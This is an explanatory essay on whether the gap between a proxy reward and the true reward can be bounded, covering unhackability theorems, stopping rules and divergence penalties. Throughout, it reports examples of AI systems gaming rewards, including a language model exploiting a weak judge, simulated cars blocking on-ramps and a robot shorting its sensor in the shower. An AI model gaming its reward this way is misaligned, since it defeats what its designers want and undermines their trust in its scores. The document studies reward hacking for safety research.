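# Can the gap between a proxy reward and the true reward ever be bounded?

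## Proxy rewards, true rewards and what a stopping rule must be told

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it does with a number called a reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The true reward is the function that would score behaviour as the designers want. They can rarely write it down or compute it, so they optimise a stand-in called the proxy reward. Training on a proxy usually raises the true reward at first, but may later lower it. Researchers discuss this decline under the names reward hacking, overoptimisation and Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

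In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded such a decline in a language model they trained to answer medical questions. These questions have no answer key, so a second, weaker model judged each answer against a checklist. The proxy was the weighted share of items it judged satisfied. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one from another model family graded the trained model on a separate benchmark. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, and at step 600 it was still below that peak. The weaker judge's score kept rising after step 240, to 72%.

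Nobody in this experiment observed the true reward. The stronger judge is another language model, about 20 times as expensive to run, and Yang and colleagues do not treat it as ground truth. They argue that a judge with a fixed bias would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape, but concede that a judge whose errors change with the system's behaviour might change the shape too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar curve on an outside medical benchmark. With a weak training judge, the benchmark score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with a stronger training judge it was still rising at the last checkpoint.

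Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the curve by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, a method later work has copied. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, so they could measure the gold score at any time. When they used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence (defined below) from the starting policy. That curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so anyone who knew α and β would know when to stop. But Gao and colleagues estimated α and β from the gold scores, which designers don't have outside the laboratory.

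A stopping rule is a test the designer uses to decide when to stop optimising the proxy. To use the rules that come with proofs, the designer needs a limit, fixed in advance, on how far the proxy can be from the true reward, but does not need to know the whole true reward.

Some imperfect proxies never cause the true reward to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. It gets every score wrong but does no harm, because it ranks every output correctly. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) paired random proxies with random true rewards in small simulated environments, and the true reward dropped from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), an error can even help, because a proxy that scores mediocre outputs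 too low can steer training past them sooner. So a useful limit has to concern the errors that change where optimisation ends up.

### Return as a dot product

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its return is the expected discounted total reward. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

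Suppose a machine has two states, idle and working. It starts idle, and at each step it can stay in its current state or switch. If γ is ½, the first step has weight 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, for a total of 2. The occupancy measure of a policy is a vector that records how much of this weight falls on each action in each state. Its four entries here are for staying idle, starting work, continuing work and stopping work, in that order. The policy of starting work at once and never stopping has the occupancy measure (0, 1, 1, 0).

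Suppose the designers want the machine to work. The true reward is −1 for each step of staying idle, +1 for each step of continuing work and 0 for any switch, so the reward vector is (−1, 0, 1, 0). Their log mostly records starts, so the proxy gives 1 for a start and only ¼ for each step of continued work, or (0, 1, ¼, 0). A policy's return is the dot product of its occupancy measure and the reward vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

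| Policy | Occupancy measure | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | (2, 0, 0, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| Start, then keep working | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Switch at every step | (0, 4/3, 0, 2/3) | 0 | 1.33 |
| Toss a coin at every step | (¾, ¾, ¼, ¼) | −0.5 | 0.81 |

The proxy's favourite is the machine that starts and stops for ever and gets nothing done.

The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides, and its corners correspond to policies that never randomise. In this example the polytope is a triangle whose corners are the first three rows of the table, and the coin-tossing policy lies inside it. Because return is a dot product, a reward function gives a direction in this space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction without leaving the polytope.

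Steepest ascent on the proxy, starting from the coin-tossing policy, follows a straight path until it reaches the edge of the triangle where the machine is never idle. By then the true return has risen from −0.5 to 0.375. From there the proxy can rise only along the edge towards constant switching, and this last stretch adds 0.03 to the proxy while the true return falls back to 0. Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall of the true reward by this kind of deflection at a boundary.

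### What counts as a loss

Regret is the true return a policy loses relative to another policy. The literature measures it against either the best possible policy or the base policy, and the two measures can give different results. The base policy is the known policy that optimisation starts from, which is the coin-tosser in the example or, for a chatbot, the language model before reward training.

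*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as ending up with less true return than the base policy had. In one of its simulations, a few automated cars are rewarded for average traffic speed. They learn to block the on-ramps, so the highway runs fast while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely, and total commute time becomes far longer than with ordinary human driving. This is hacking by that definition, but the idle-or-working machine's behaviour is not. When fully optimised on the proxy, the machine has a true return of 0, half a point better than its base policy, the coin-tosser. Its regret against the best policy is a full point, which is the entire difference in return between working steadily and not working at all.

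A stopping rule may guarantee only that the true reward has not fallen on the way to the stopping point, which is weaker than a limit on either regret. A rule that halts training before the first step meets this guarantee. So does a rule that stops the machine at the edge of the triangle, where the true return is 0.375 and the regret against the best policy is 0.625. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, given a correct limit on the error, prevented the fall in all their experiments, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

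A policy whose true reward has not dropped isn't necessarily good, since a policy can improve on a worthless starting point and still be worthless. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe a humanoid robot with a randomly initialised controller, which will fall over and lie there. They call this performance useless but benign, and reserve "catastrophic" for results below a safety threshold set no higher than that level. A guarantee relative to such a base policy could prevent catastrophe, but it wouldn't ensure that the robot does anything useful.

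### Ways of stating how wrong a proxy can be

An error bound can take several forms. The figures below are for the idle-or-working machine.

- Largest error anywhere: |proxy − true| ≤ c for every action in every state. Here c = 1.
- Average error or correlation under a base policy: the typical gap, or the correlation r, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Here the average gap is 0.84 and r is 0.43.
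- Angle between the rewards: the projected angle θ, which leaves out the parts of each reward that cannot affect how policies are ranked. Here θ is about 44 degrees.
- Limits on the tail of the error: a requirement that extreme errors become rare quickly enough. Four entries are too few to have a tail.

The largest error is the easiest measure to understand and probably the least useful. Laidlaw and colleagues object that in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so no modest c exists. The size of the error is also a poor guide to its effect. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that multiplying a reward by a large constant changes it a lot without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative are very close to each other but rank all policies in opposite orders. The projected angle avoids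 both problems. It is 0 degrees when two rewards rank all policies alike and 180 degrees when they rank them in reverse.

Averages have a different weakness, because they depend on whose behaviour they cover. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) averages the absolute error over the states and actions that the policy under evaluation visits, so the average changes as training changes the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use the states and actions that a fixed base policy visits, and call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward over those visits is r, where r is above zero. A designer could check that correlation before training. But even if it is high, the proxy can still be badly wrong in states the base policy seldom visits or for actions it seldom takes.

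*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a small example in which a base policy gives one of three answers, with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the base policy's answers, proxy and quality have a high correlation of 0.88, but the rare third answer has the highest proxy score and the lowest quality.

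Bounds that hold only near the base policy need a measure of how far a policy has moved from it. The common one is KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the new distribution P and the base distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, less one:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ( P(x) / Q(x) − 1 )

Suppose the optimised policy always gives the first answer, the good one. Its probability has roughly doubled, from 0.49 to 1, so the KL divergence is log(1/0.49) = 0.71 and the chi-squared divergence is 1/0.49 − 1 = 1.04. If the policy always gives the third answer, the bad one, that answer's probability has grown fiftyfold, so the KL divergence is 3.91 and the chi-squared divergence is 49. KL therefore penalises the bad answer between five and six times as much as the good one, and chi-squared penalises it 47 times as much. A chi-squared penalty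 of the same strength thus gives much more protection against behaviour that the base policy almost never shows.

Limits on the tails of the proxy's error matter for the same reason. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that KL divergence can fail as a safeguard when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

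### What it means to know a bound

Saying that the error bound is known may mean only that it holds. In the example, θ is about 44 degrees whether or not anybody works it out. It may also mean that the designer has assumed the bound by entering 45 degrees into the stopping rule. In the most demanding sense, the designer has evidence for the bound that does not presuppose it.

A proof about a stopping rule only has to assume that the bound on the gap between proxy and true reward holds, so anyone deciding whether to trust the rule needs evidence for that bound. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the bound is set too low, their rule can in the worst case allow as much decline in true reward as having no rule at all, and the mistake may not show in the proxy score.

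A designer can easily produce evidence that assumes its own conclusion by accident. Say the designer tests a learned reward model on human ratings held back from training and finds it accurate. The result is evidence about the true reward only if the ratings track that reward. It also covers only answers like those in the test set, and as Skalse and colleagues note, optimising the reward model moves the system away from such answers. If the designer applies the accuracy figure to the optimised system anyway, they assume that the proxy is close to the true reward, which the test was meant to establish.

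How much independent evidence a designer can gather depends on their access to the true reward, meaning any measurement of it, exact or noisy. Gao and colleagues had full access because they chose the gold model that stood in for the true reward. Researchers who write the true reward into a simulator also have full access. A designer with no access has only the proxy and the reasoning behind it, with no observations to check them against. Most real projects have limited access, such as some expert scores, some audited outcomes, or a set of comparisons in which a person picked the better of two answers. If the proxy was learned from some of those comparisons, they are no longer independent evidence about it.

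Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how far limited access can go. In their model nobody ever observes the true reward, and the designer has M comparisons and a budget K for KL divergence from the base policy. Whatever method the designer uses, the expected gain over the base policy cannot exceed

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes the logarithm, a larger budget cannot raise this ceiling and only adds room to exploit the proxy's errors. Comparisons are a slow way to raise it, since doubling their number adds at most 0.7 to the logarithm. The model assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution, independently from answer to answer, which is convenient and rather generous.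 And to test the formula, Aouad and colleagues again used a large gold model in place of people, so they studied limited access from a position of full access.

Researchers have given four answers to whether a bound can be justified without observing the true reward. The first is that no bound can be known in general, because any non-constant proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward will score some policy above a truly better one, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). The second is that a designer may assume a bound and treat every guarantee as conditional on it, as in Karwowski and colleagues' angle-based stopping rule. The third is that a bound holds near ordinary behaviour, so a system that stays close to its base policy is safe unless the proxy contains rare and enormous errors. Laidlaw and colleagues argue along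 these lines, as did Jessica Taylor, whose "quantilizer" is an agent that picks at random from the better-scoring part of a base distribution (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The fourth is that some access to the true reward is enough to measure the error, for instance with the distances between reward functions in *STARC*, provided that a measurement made before optimisation still holds after it.

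## The case against any safe proxy: the unhackability theorems

An imperfect proxy would be harmless if it could never rise while the true reward fell, and a designer who had one would not need a stopping rule. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues proved that, for systems that can randomise their actions, a harmless proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives all policies the same return.

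### Hackable and unhackable pairs

Take two reward functions and a set of policies, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the returns of a policy π under each reward. The pair is hackable on that set if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and unhackable otherwise. Ties do not count as conflicts, so a pair can be unhackable even if one return changes while the other stays still. The definition also ignores how training might get from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues left this out on purpose, because nobody can predict well which policies reinforcement learning will find. They mention a much-studied simulated runner, the Half-Cheetah, which under better optimisation learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

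Their main example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A deterministic policy is a list of the rooms the robot cleans, so there are eight, and a reward function lists the value of each room. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1] but the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, with the proxy [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable over the eight policies. To score higher on the proxy, the robot must clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms. That adds at least 1 to the true return, and skipping the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true return cannot fall.

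If the designer asks only for the attic, with the proxy [1, 0, 0], the pair is hackable. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen to cleaning just the attic raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1.

Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value also depends on the exact values. The proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable if the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], but hackable if it is [1, 1.5, 3], because the kitchen is then worth more than the attic and bedroom together. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which details a designer may leave out. The designer has to check that the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders, which requires knowing the true reward.

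Even unhackability is a fairly weak guarantee. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], the robot could stop cleaning the kitchen without lowering its proxy return, and the true return would drop from 3 to 2. The definition doesn't count this as hacking because the two policies tie on proxy return.

### What randomising does

The proxy [1, 1, 0] works over the eight deterministic policies because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Now let it clean rooms with some probability, and compare two policies:

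- Clean only the attic, with probability 0.6. The proxy return is 0.6 and the true return is 0.6.
- Clean the attic with probability 0.5 and the kitchen always. The proxy return is 0.5 and the true return is 1.5.

If the robot stops cleaning the kitchen so that it can clean the attic slightly more often, its proxy return rises by 0.1 and its true return falls by 0.9, so the pair is hackable after all. When the robot could only clean a room or leave it dirty, any proxy gain was at least 1, which was enough to make up for a dirty kitchen. Once it can clean a room with some probability, the proxy gain can be as small as 0.001, while a dirty kitchen still lowers the true return by 1.

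A pass/fail proxy fails in the same way. Suppose three outcomes have true values of 0, 0.4 and 1, and the proxy gives 0 to the worst and 1 to the other two. The proxy never reverses the true order of two outcomes, but it can still misorder policies. A policy that always gets the middle outcome has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 0.4, while one that gets the worst or the best outcome with equal probability has a return of 0.5 on both. Skalse and colleagues use a similar example, in which the proxy is a step function and the true reward is a smooth, bell-shaped curve.

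### Theorem 1 and why it holds

A reward is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set gets the same return. Two rewards are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies in the same order.

Theorem 1 applies to any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. If a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set of policies are equivalent on it. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy close enough to it, so the designer could slightly raise or lower any of that policy's action probabilities without leaving the set. The set of all policies meets this condition.

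The cleaning robot shows why the theorem holds. A randomising robot's policy consists of its probabilities of cleaning each of the three rooms, so the possible policies fill a cube with the eight deterministic policies at the corners. At the centre, where each probability is 0.5, the true return is 1.5 and the return under the proxy [1, 1, 0] is 1. The policies with a true return of 1.5 lie on one plane through the centre, and those with a proxy return of 1 lie on another, at a different tilt. The two planes divide the cube into wedges, and in one wedge the true return is higher than at the centre while the proxy return is lower. The policy (0.45, 0.45, 0.7) is in that wedge, with a true return of 1.6 and a proxy return of 0.9. A step from the centre in the same direction but a thousand times smaller would also land in the wedge.

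The wedges disappear only if the two sheets coincide. The two rewards then rank nearby policies either in the same order or in exactly reverse order, and a pair that ranks them in reverse is hackable.

For tasks with many steps, occupancy measures replace the cube. Return is the dot product of the reward and the occupancy measure, so policies with equal returns again lie on flat sheets. Most of the technical work in the proof is showing that an open set of policies corresponds to an open region of occupancy measures, which leaves room to step into the wedge. Because return is linear, each reward's sheets have the same tilt everywhere. If the sheets of two rewards coincide near one policy, they are parallel everywhere, and the two rewards agree on every policy in the set.

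A shorter argument works for agents that can remember what they did before. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. The agent can toss a weighted coin at the start, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy π therefore has the same return as the mixture with λ = α under the first reward, and the same return as the mixture with λ = β under the second. If α and β differed, the mixture with λ halfway between them would have a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other, making the pair hackable. So α and β are equal for every policy, and the two rewards give the same ranking.

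An agent without memory can't use this trick in general. In a corridor, choosing left or right once and sticking with it is different from choosing again at every step. This is why the proof of Theorem 1 uses occupancy measures.

### Equivalent, trivial and constant

People often misstate the theorem by following the paper's own abstract, according to which two rewards can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. But [1, 1, 1] and [2, 2, 2] are unhackable because they rank all policies alike, and neither is trivial. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse's later summary on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI safety research), correctly states that either the two rewards are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial.

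A trivial reward doesn't have to be constant either. In the idle-or-working machine from the previous section, the reward (0, ½, −½, −1) is positive for starting work and negative for continuing or stopping, yet every policy has a return of exactly 0.

That reward is an example of potential shaping. The designer gives each state a number, then adds to each step's reward the next state's discounted number minus the current state's number. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for the starting state's number, which no policy can change. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) lists the changes to a reward that leave the ranking of all policies unchanged: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward among the possible next states without changing its expected value. The projected angle between two non-trivial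 rewards is zero exactly when they differ only in these ways.

Laidlaw and colleagues summarise the theorem as saying that an unhackable proxy must equal the true reward up to scaling. This is a little too strict, because the proxy can also differ by a trivial reward. Adding the trivial reward above to the machine's true reward (−1, 0, 1, 0) gives (−1, ½, ½, −1), which looks quite different, but every policy has the same return under both. A designer could therefore write down a perfectly safe proxy that looks very little like the true reward, though the theorem doesn't help anyone recognise one.

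### Near-optimal and near-deterministic policies

Excluding policies that no competent training process would produce does not remove the conflicts, at least for two ways of doing so. Corollary 2 extends Theorem 1 to the set of policies whose return is within any fixed ε > 0 of the best, and to the set of policies that, in every state, take some action with probability at least δ, for any δ below 1. The theorem applies because both sets contain open sets.

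The robot with the proxy [1, 1, 0] illustrates both cases. If it always cleans the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen, its proxy return is 2, the maximum, and its true return is 2. If it always cleans the attic and kitchen and cleans the bedroom 95% of the time, its proxy return is 1.95 and its true return is 2.95. Both policies are nearly deterministic and nearly optimal under the proxy, but their true returns differ by 0.95, almost a whole room.

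Skalse's summary extends the result to policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. Staying close to the base policy therefore cannot remove every conflict between the proxy and true rewards, although it may keep the conflicts small. This is why Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the two rewards be correlated under a base policy.

### Finite sets of policies, and a correction

Theorem 2 is the paper's positive result. As first published, it applied to any finite set of policies containing at least two with different occupancy measures. Under that version, for any reward function there is a second, non-trivial one that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it.

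We can find this second reward by gradually changing the original into its negative. Eventually some policies must swap order, and just before the first swap they tie. The reward at that point gives equal value to some policies that the original ranked differently, but it reverses no rankings. In the robot's case, we start from [1, 1, 1] and lower the value of the kitchen. Over the eight deterministic policies, the original and the new reward stay unhackable down to and including [1, 1, 0]. If the kitchen's value falls below 0, the robot scores higher on the new reward by leaving the kitchen dirty.

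Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, noticed that the theorem needs one more condition. The occupancy measures, which they call visit counts, must not all lie on a single line. Two policies are enough to show the problem, since any two points lie on a line. If the robot can only clean the attic or do nothing, every non-trivial reward ranks one above the other, so two non-trivial rewards either agree completely or conflict. The same happens with any number of policies on a line, because a reward that ties two of them ties them all. With the extra condition, the original proof works. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the oversight minor, and it doesn't affect Theorem 1.

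Theorem 2 is probably of little practical use even when corrected. According to Skalse's summary, the second reward is essentially a small perturbation of the original, so the designer would need to know the true reward almost completely to build it.

Unhackability on a very small set of policies can still be useful if the set contains the right ones. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct a faulty proxy with a term learned from preferences between the trained policy's behavior and a reference policy's. They prove that once the trained policy stops changing, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The repaired proxy and the true reward are therefore unhackable on the set of just those two policies. The proof assumes noiseless preferences that follow the true reward in a particular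 way, so the guarantee depends on access to the true reward.

It also does not cover any third policy. In their simulations of traffic control and pandemic policy, training for longer on the repaired reward maintained or improved the true return. In a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, longer training eventually made the true return worse.

### The same geometry in world models

Bhamidipaty and colleagues were mainly interested in world models, learned simulations of an environment that a system can use for planning. A world model can be wrong about what happens next even if the reward is right. They call a model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in the real environment. This is the definition of hackability, applied to the transition probabilities instead of the reward.

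The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't carry over, because return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead compare gradients. The gradient of a return at a given policy is the direction in which small changes to the action probabilities raise that return fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. If they point the same way throughout an open set of policies, the two returns must rank all policies alike. This is because return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions cannot agree in one region and disagree in another. Theorem 1 follows as a special case.

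The gradient argument is useful for modern systems, which Theorem 1 does not strictly cover. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent form a lower-dimensional subset of the space of all policies and contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that only some such infinite sets allow unhackable pairs, but they do not fully characterize which ones do.

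The robot example can illustrate both outcomes. If the robot can either clean the attic and bedroom or clean only the kitchen, with any probability of each, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable because cleaning the attic and bedroom always scores higher on both rewards. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also clean the attic and bedroom with probability 0.4 and otherwise do nothing. This policy scores 0.8 on both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

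Wherever the gradients of a neural network's proxy and true returns with respect to its weights are both non-zero and point in different directions, some small change to the weights raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Avoiding every such conflict would require the two gradients to line up at practically every setting of the weights, and there is no reason to expect that of an imperfect proxy.

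### How large the conflicts are

Theorem 1 rules out a guarantee that the proxy and true rewards never conflict. It has no bearing on how large the conflicts are, because hackability is a yes-or-no property. The table below shows five proxies for the cleaning robot, with a true reward of [1, 1, 1] and randomised policies allowed. The third column gives the limit on how much true return the robot can lose by switching to a policy with a higher proxy return. The last column gives the lowest true return among the policies with the highest proxy return.

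| Proxy | Hackable | Largest true loss | Lowest true return at the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 2, 2] | no | 0 | 3 |
| [1, 1, 0.99] | yes | 0.01 | 3 |
| [1, 1, 0] | yes | 1 | 2 |
| [1, 0, 0] | yes | 2 | 1 |
| [−1, −1, −1] | yes | 3 | 0 |

The proxy [1, 1, 0.99] is hackable, but fully optimising it produces a perfectly clean house, and following it where it conflicts with the true reward never loses more than a hundredth of a room. The theorem puts it in the same class as a reward for leaving everything dirty. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this second reward, the negative of the true reward, was never a reasonable proxy, so a good definition of reward hacking should exclude it.

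Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showing that optimising a proxy that leaves out some of what matters can push the true reward arbitrarily low. The result applies when each additional unit of a good adds less value than the last and requires giving up more of the other goods.

The size of the disagreements can be bounded even where an impossibility theorem holds. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that practically every imperfect world model is exploitable, but also that the disagreements are small if the model is accurate enough. They call a model ε-exploitable if the returns of some pair of policies have opposite orders in the model and in the real environment, and differ by more than ε in both. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the model's predictions of the next state are off by at most 0.001 in total variation distance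 (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event). Then no disagreement can exceed about 0.1, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 10.

The same reasoning works for rewards. If the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than c, the two returns of any policy differ by at most c/(1 − γ). So if the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, the policies' returns differ by at most c/(1 − γ) under at least one of the rewards. For the idle-or-working machine, c is 1 and γ is ½, so the limit is 2. The largest actual disagreement is 0.35, so the limit is loose. Calculating it also requires knowing c, and Theorem 1 neither gives c nor shows that a designer could never find it.

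### Whether training will run into them

By Theorem 1, the two returns conflict wherever their gradients differ in direction at all. But a small training step along the proxy's gradient lowers the true return only if the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. This is why steepest ascent could at first raise both returns for the idle-or-working machine, even though the pair was hackable from the start.

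Experiments are consistent with the theorems. Karwowski and colleagues tested pairs of random reward functions. Two such functions almost never rank all policies alike, so nearly all the pairs must have been hackable, but the true reward fell in only about a fifth of the runs. Skalse and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. Neither figure is a good estimate for real projects, because designers don't choose proxies at random or intend them to fail.

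Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that their definition is arguably too strict. Their main concern is that the definition is symmetric, so it treats a behaviour with high true reward and low proxy reward the same as the reverse. A complicated behaviour of the first kind makes a pair hackable, but it hardly matters if training would never have produced it. Their example is a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple behaviours of this kind are more concerning because they may appear early in training, leading the designer to trust the proxy, and then disappear as optimisation continues. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work should weight conflicts by how likely they are to arise in training, or count only those that reduce the true reward by more than some ε.

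Skalse and colleagues draw stronger practical conclusions than this. They write that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimised. They recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. They also argue that a reward for a narrow task will always conflict somewhere with broader human values. Theorem 1 does imply that any learned reward that isn't exactly right is almost certainly hackable, but it doesn't follow that optimising the reward is unsafe, since the conflict may be as small as a hundredth of a room. Skalse and colleagues concede that their strict definition weakens the conclusion.

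"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" recommends limiting the set of possible policies, limiting optimisation, or no longer relying on reward functions. Its corollaries show that some ways of limiting the policies are not enough. Keeping a system near its base policy, or among policies that score well on the proxy, still leaves an open set of policies, on which the proxy and the true reward will sometimes conflict. Such a limit therefore helps only if those conflicts are small. Limiting optimisation helps only if the designer knows when to stop. Both approaches require some estimate of how wrong the proxy is.

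## Whether the proxy carries any evidence of its own error

A designer can't bound a proxy's error using only what every designer already has, which is the proxy, a description of the environment, and a record of the policies that training passed through and their proxy scores. Adding assumptions about how someone came to write the proxy can make a bound possible, but the bound is only as good as those assumptions.

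### One training record, four true rewards

Steepest ascent moved the idle-or-working machine from choosing by coin toss to the edge of the triangle, and then to constant switching. Because it used only the proxy, the record of every step would be the same whatever the designers wanted. The table shows four things they might have wanted.

| True reward | Angle to the proxy | True return at the start | At the edge | At the end |
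|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, ¼, 0), the proxy itself | 0° | 0.81 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| (−1, 0, 1, 0), steady work | 44° | −0.50 | 0.38 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, −¾), work without stoppages | 90° | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.50 |
| (0, −1, −¼, 0), the proxy's negative | 180° | −0.81 | −1.30 | −1.33 |

Suppose a rule takes the environment, the proxy and the training record, and returns an upper bound on the projected angle. Its inputs are identical in all four rows, so it returns the same number in each. That number must be 180° to be correct in the last row, but 180° is the largest possible angle, so the bound rules nothing out. The same holds for every non-trivial proxy, because the true reward could be its negative. A randomised rule that is right 95% of the time whatever the true reward must also return 180° at least 95% of the time, even when the proxy is perfect.

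The argument works because it assumes nothing about where the proxy came from, so it applies equally to a careful engineer's proxy and a list of random numbers. The argument also requires that nothing in the record depend on the true reward. An engineer who notices that the machine keeps stopping is using her knowledge of what she wants, which is a form of access to the true reward.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two hand-written cleaning policies in a small example. One hides whatever dirt it is standing on, and the other carries dirt to the bin. Over 20 random layouts, their average proxy scores were 24.0 and 23.9, while their true rewards were 0 and 3.6. The experimenters could see the difference only because they had written the true reward themselves.

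Proofs of safety have to get their bound from something other than the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, for instance, assumes an "error envelope", a function that caps the error at each distance from the base policy, and uses it to limit how far a policy's proxy score can exceed its true score. The paper calls validating such an envelope for a real evaluator a separate empirical problem.

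### Corrupted rewards and irrational people

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses the same symmetry to prove a lower bound on worst-case regret, measured against the best policy. In its model, every state has a true reward, and a corruption function converts it into the reward the agent observes. The theorem assumes that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Under these assumptions, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent, however it explores and learns.

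The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image that replaces every true reward r with 1 − r and adjusts the corruption so that the agent observes the same things in both. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. If it collects a true total of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals any policy could collect in the original. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and G − m in the mirror. These add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of that sum.

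Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. The robot might suspect that the shower reward is corrupt and bake cakes instead, but for all it knows the cake reward is the corrupt one. They don't find the theorem surprising, because if the reward can be corrupted in any way at all, the observed reward has no connection to the true one.

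Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reached a similar result for inferring a person's goals from behaviour. They suppose an observer knows the environment and the person's policy completely, and wants to split the policy into a reward and a planner. The planner is a function from rewards to policies that contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because one possible planner produces that policy for every reward.

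The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation of the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, and showed that this measure cannot distinguish a reward from its negative. If planner p produces the observed behaviour from reward R, then a planner that flips the sign of its input before running p produces the same behaviour from −R. The two sign flips add very little to the program's length, so the two explanations are almost equally simple. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make the program for any explanation short.

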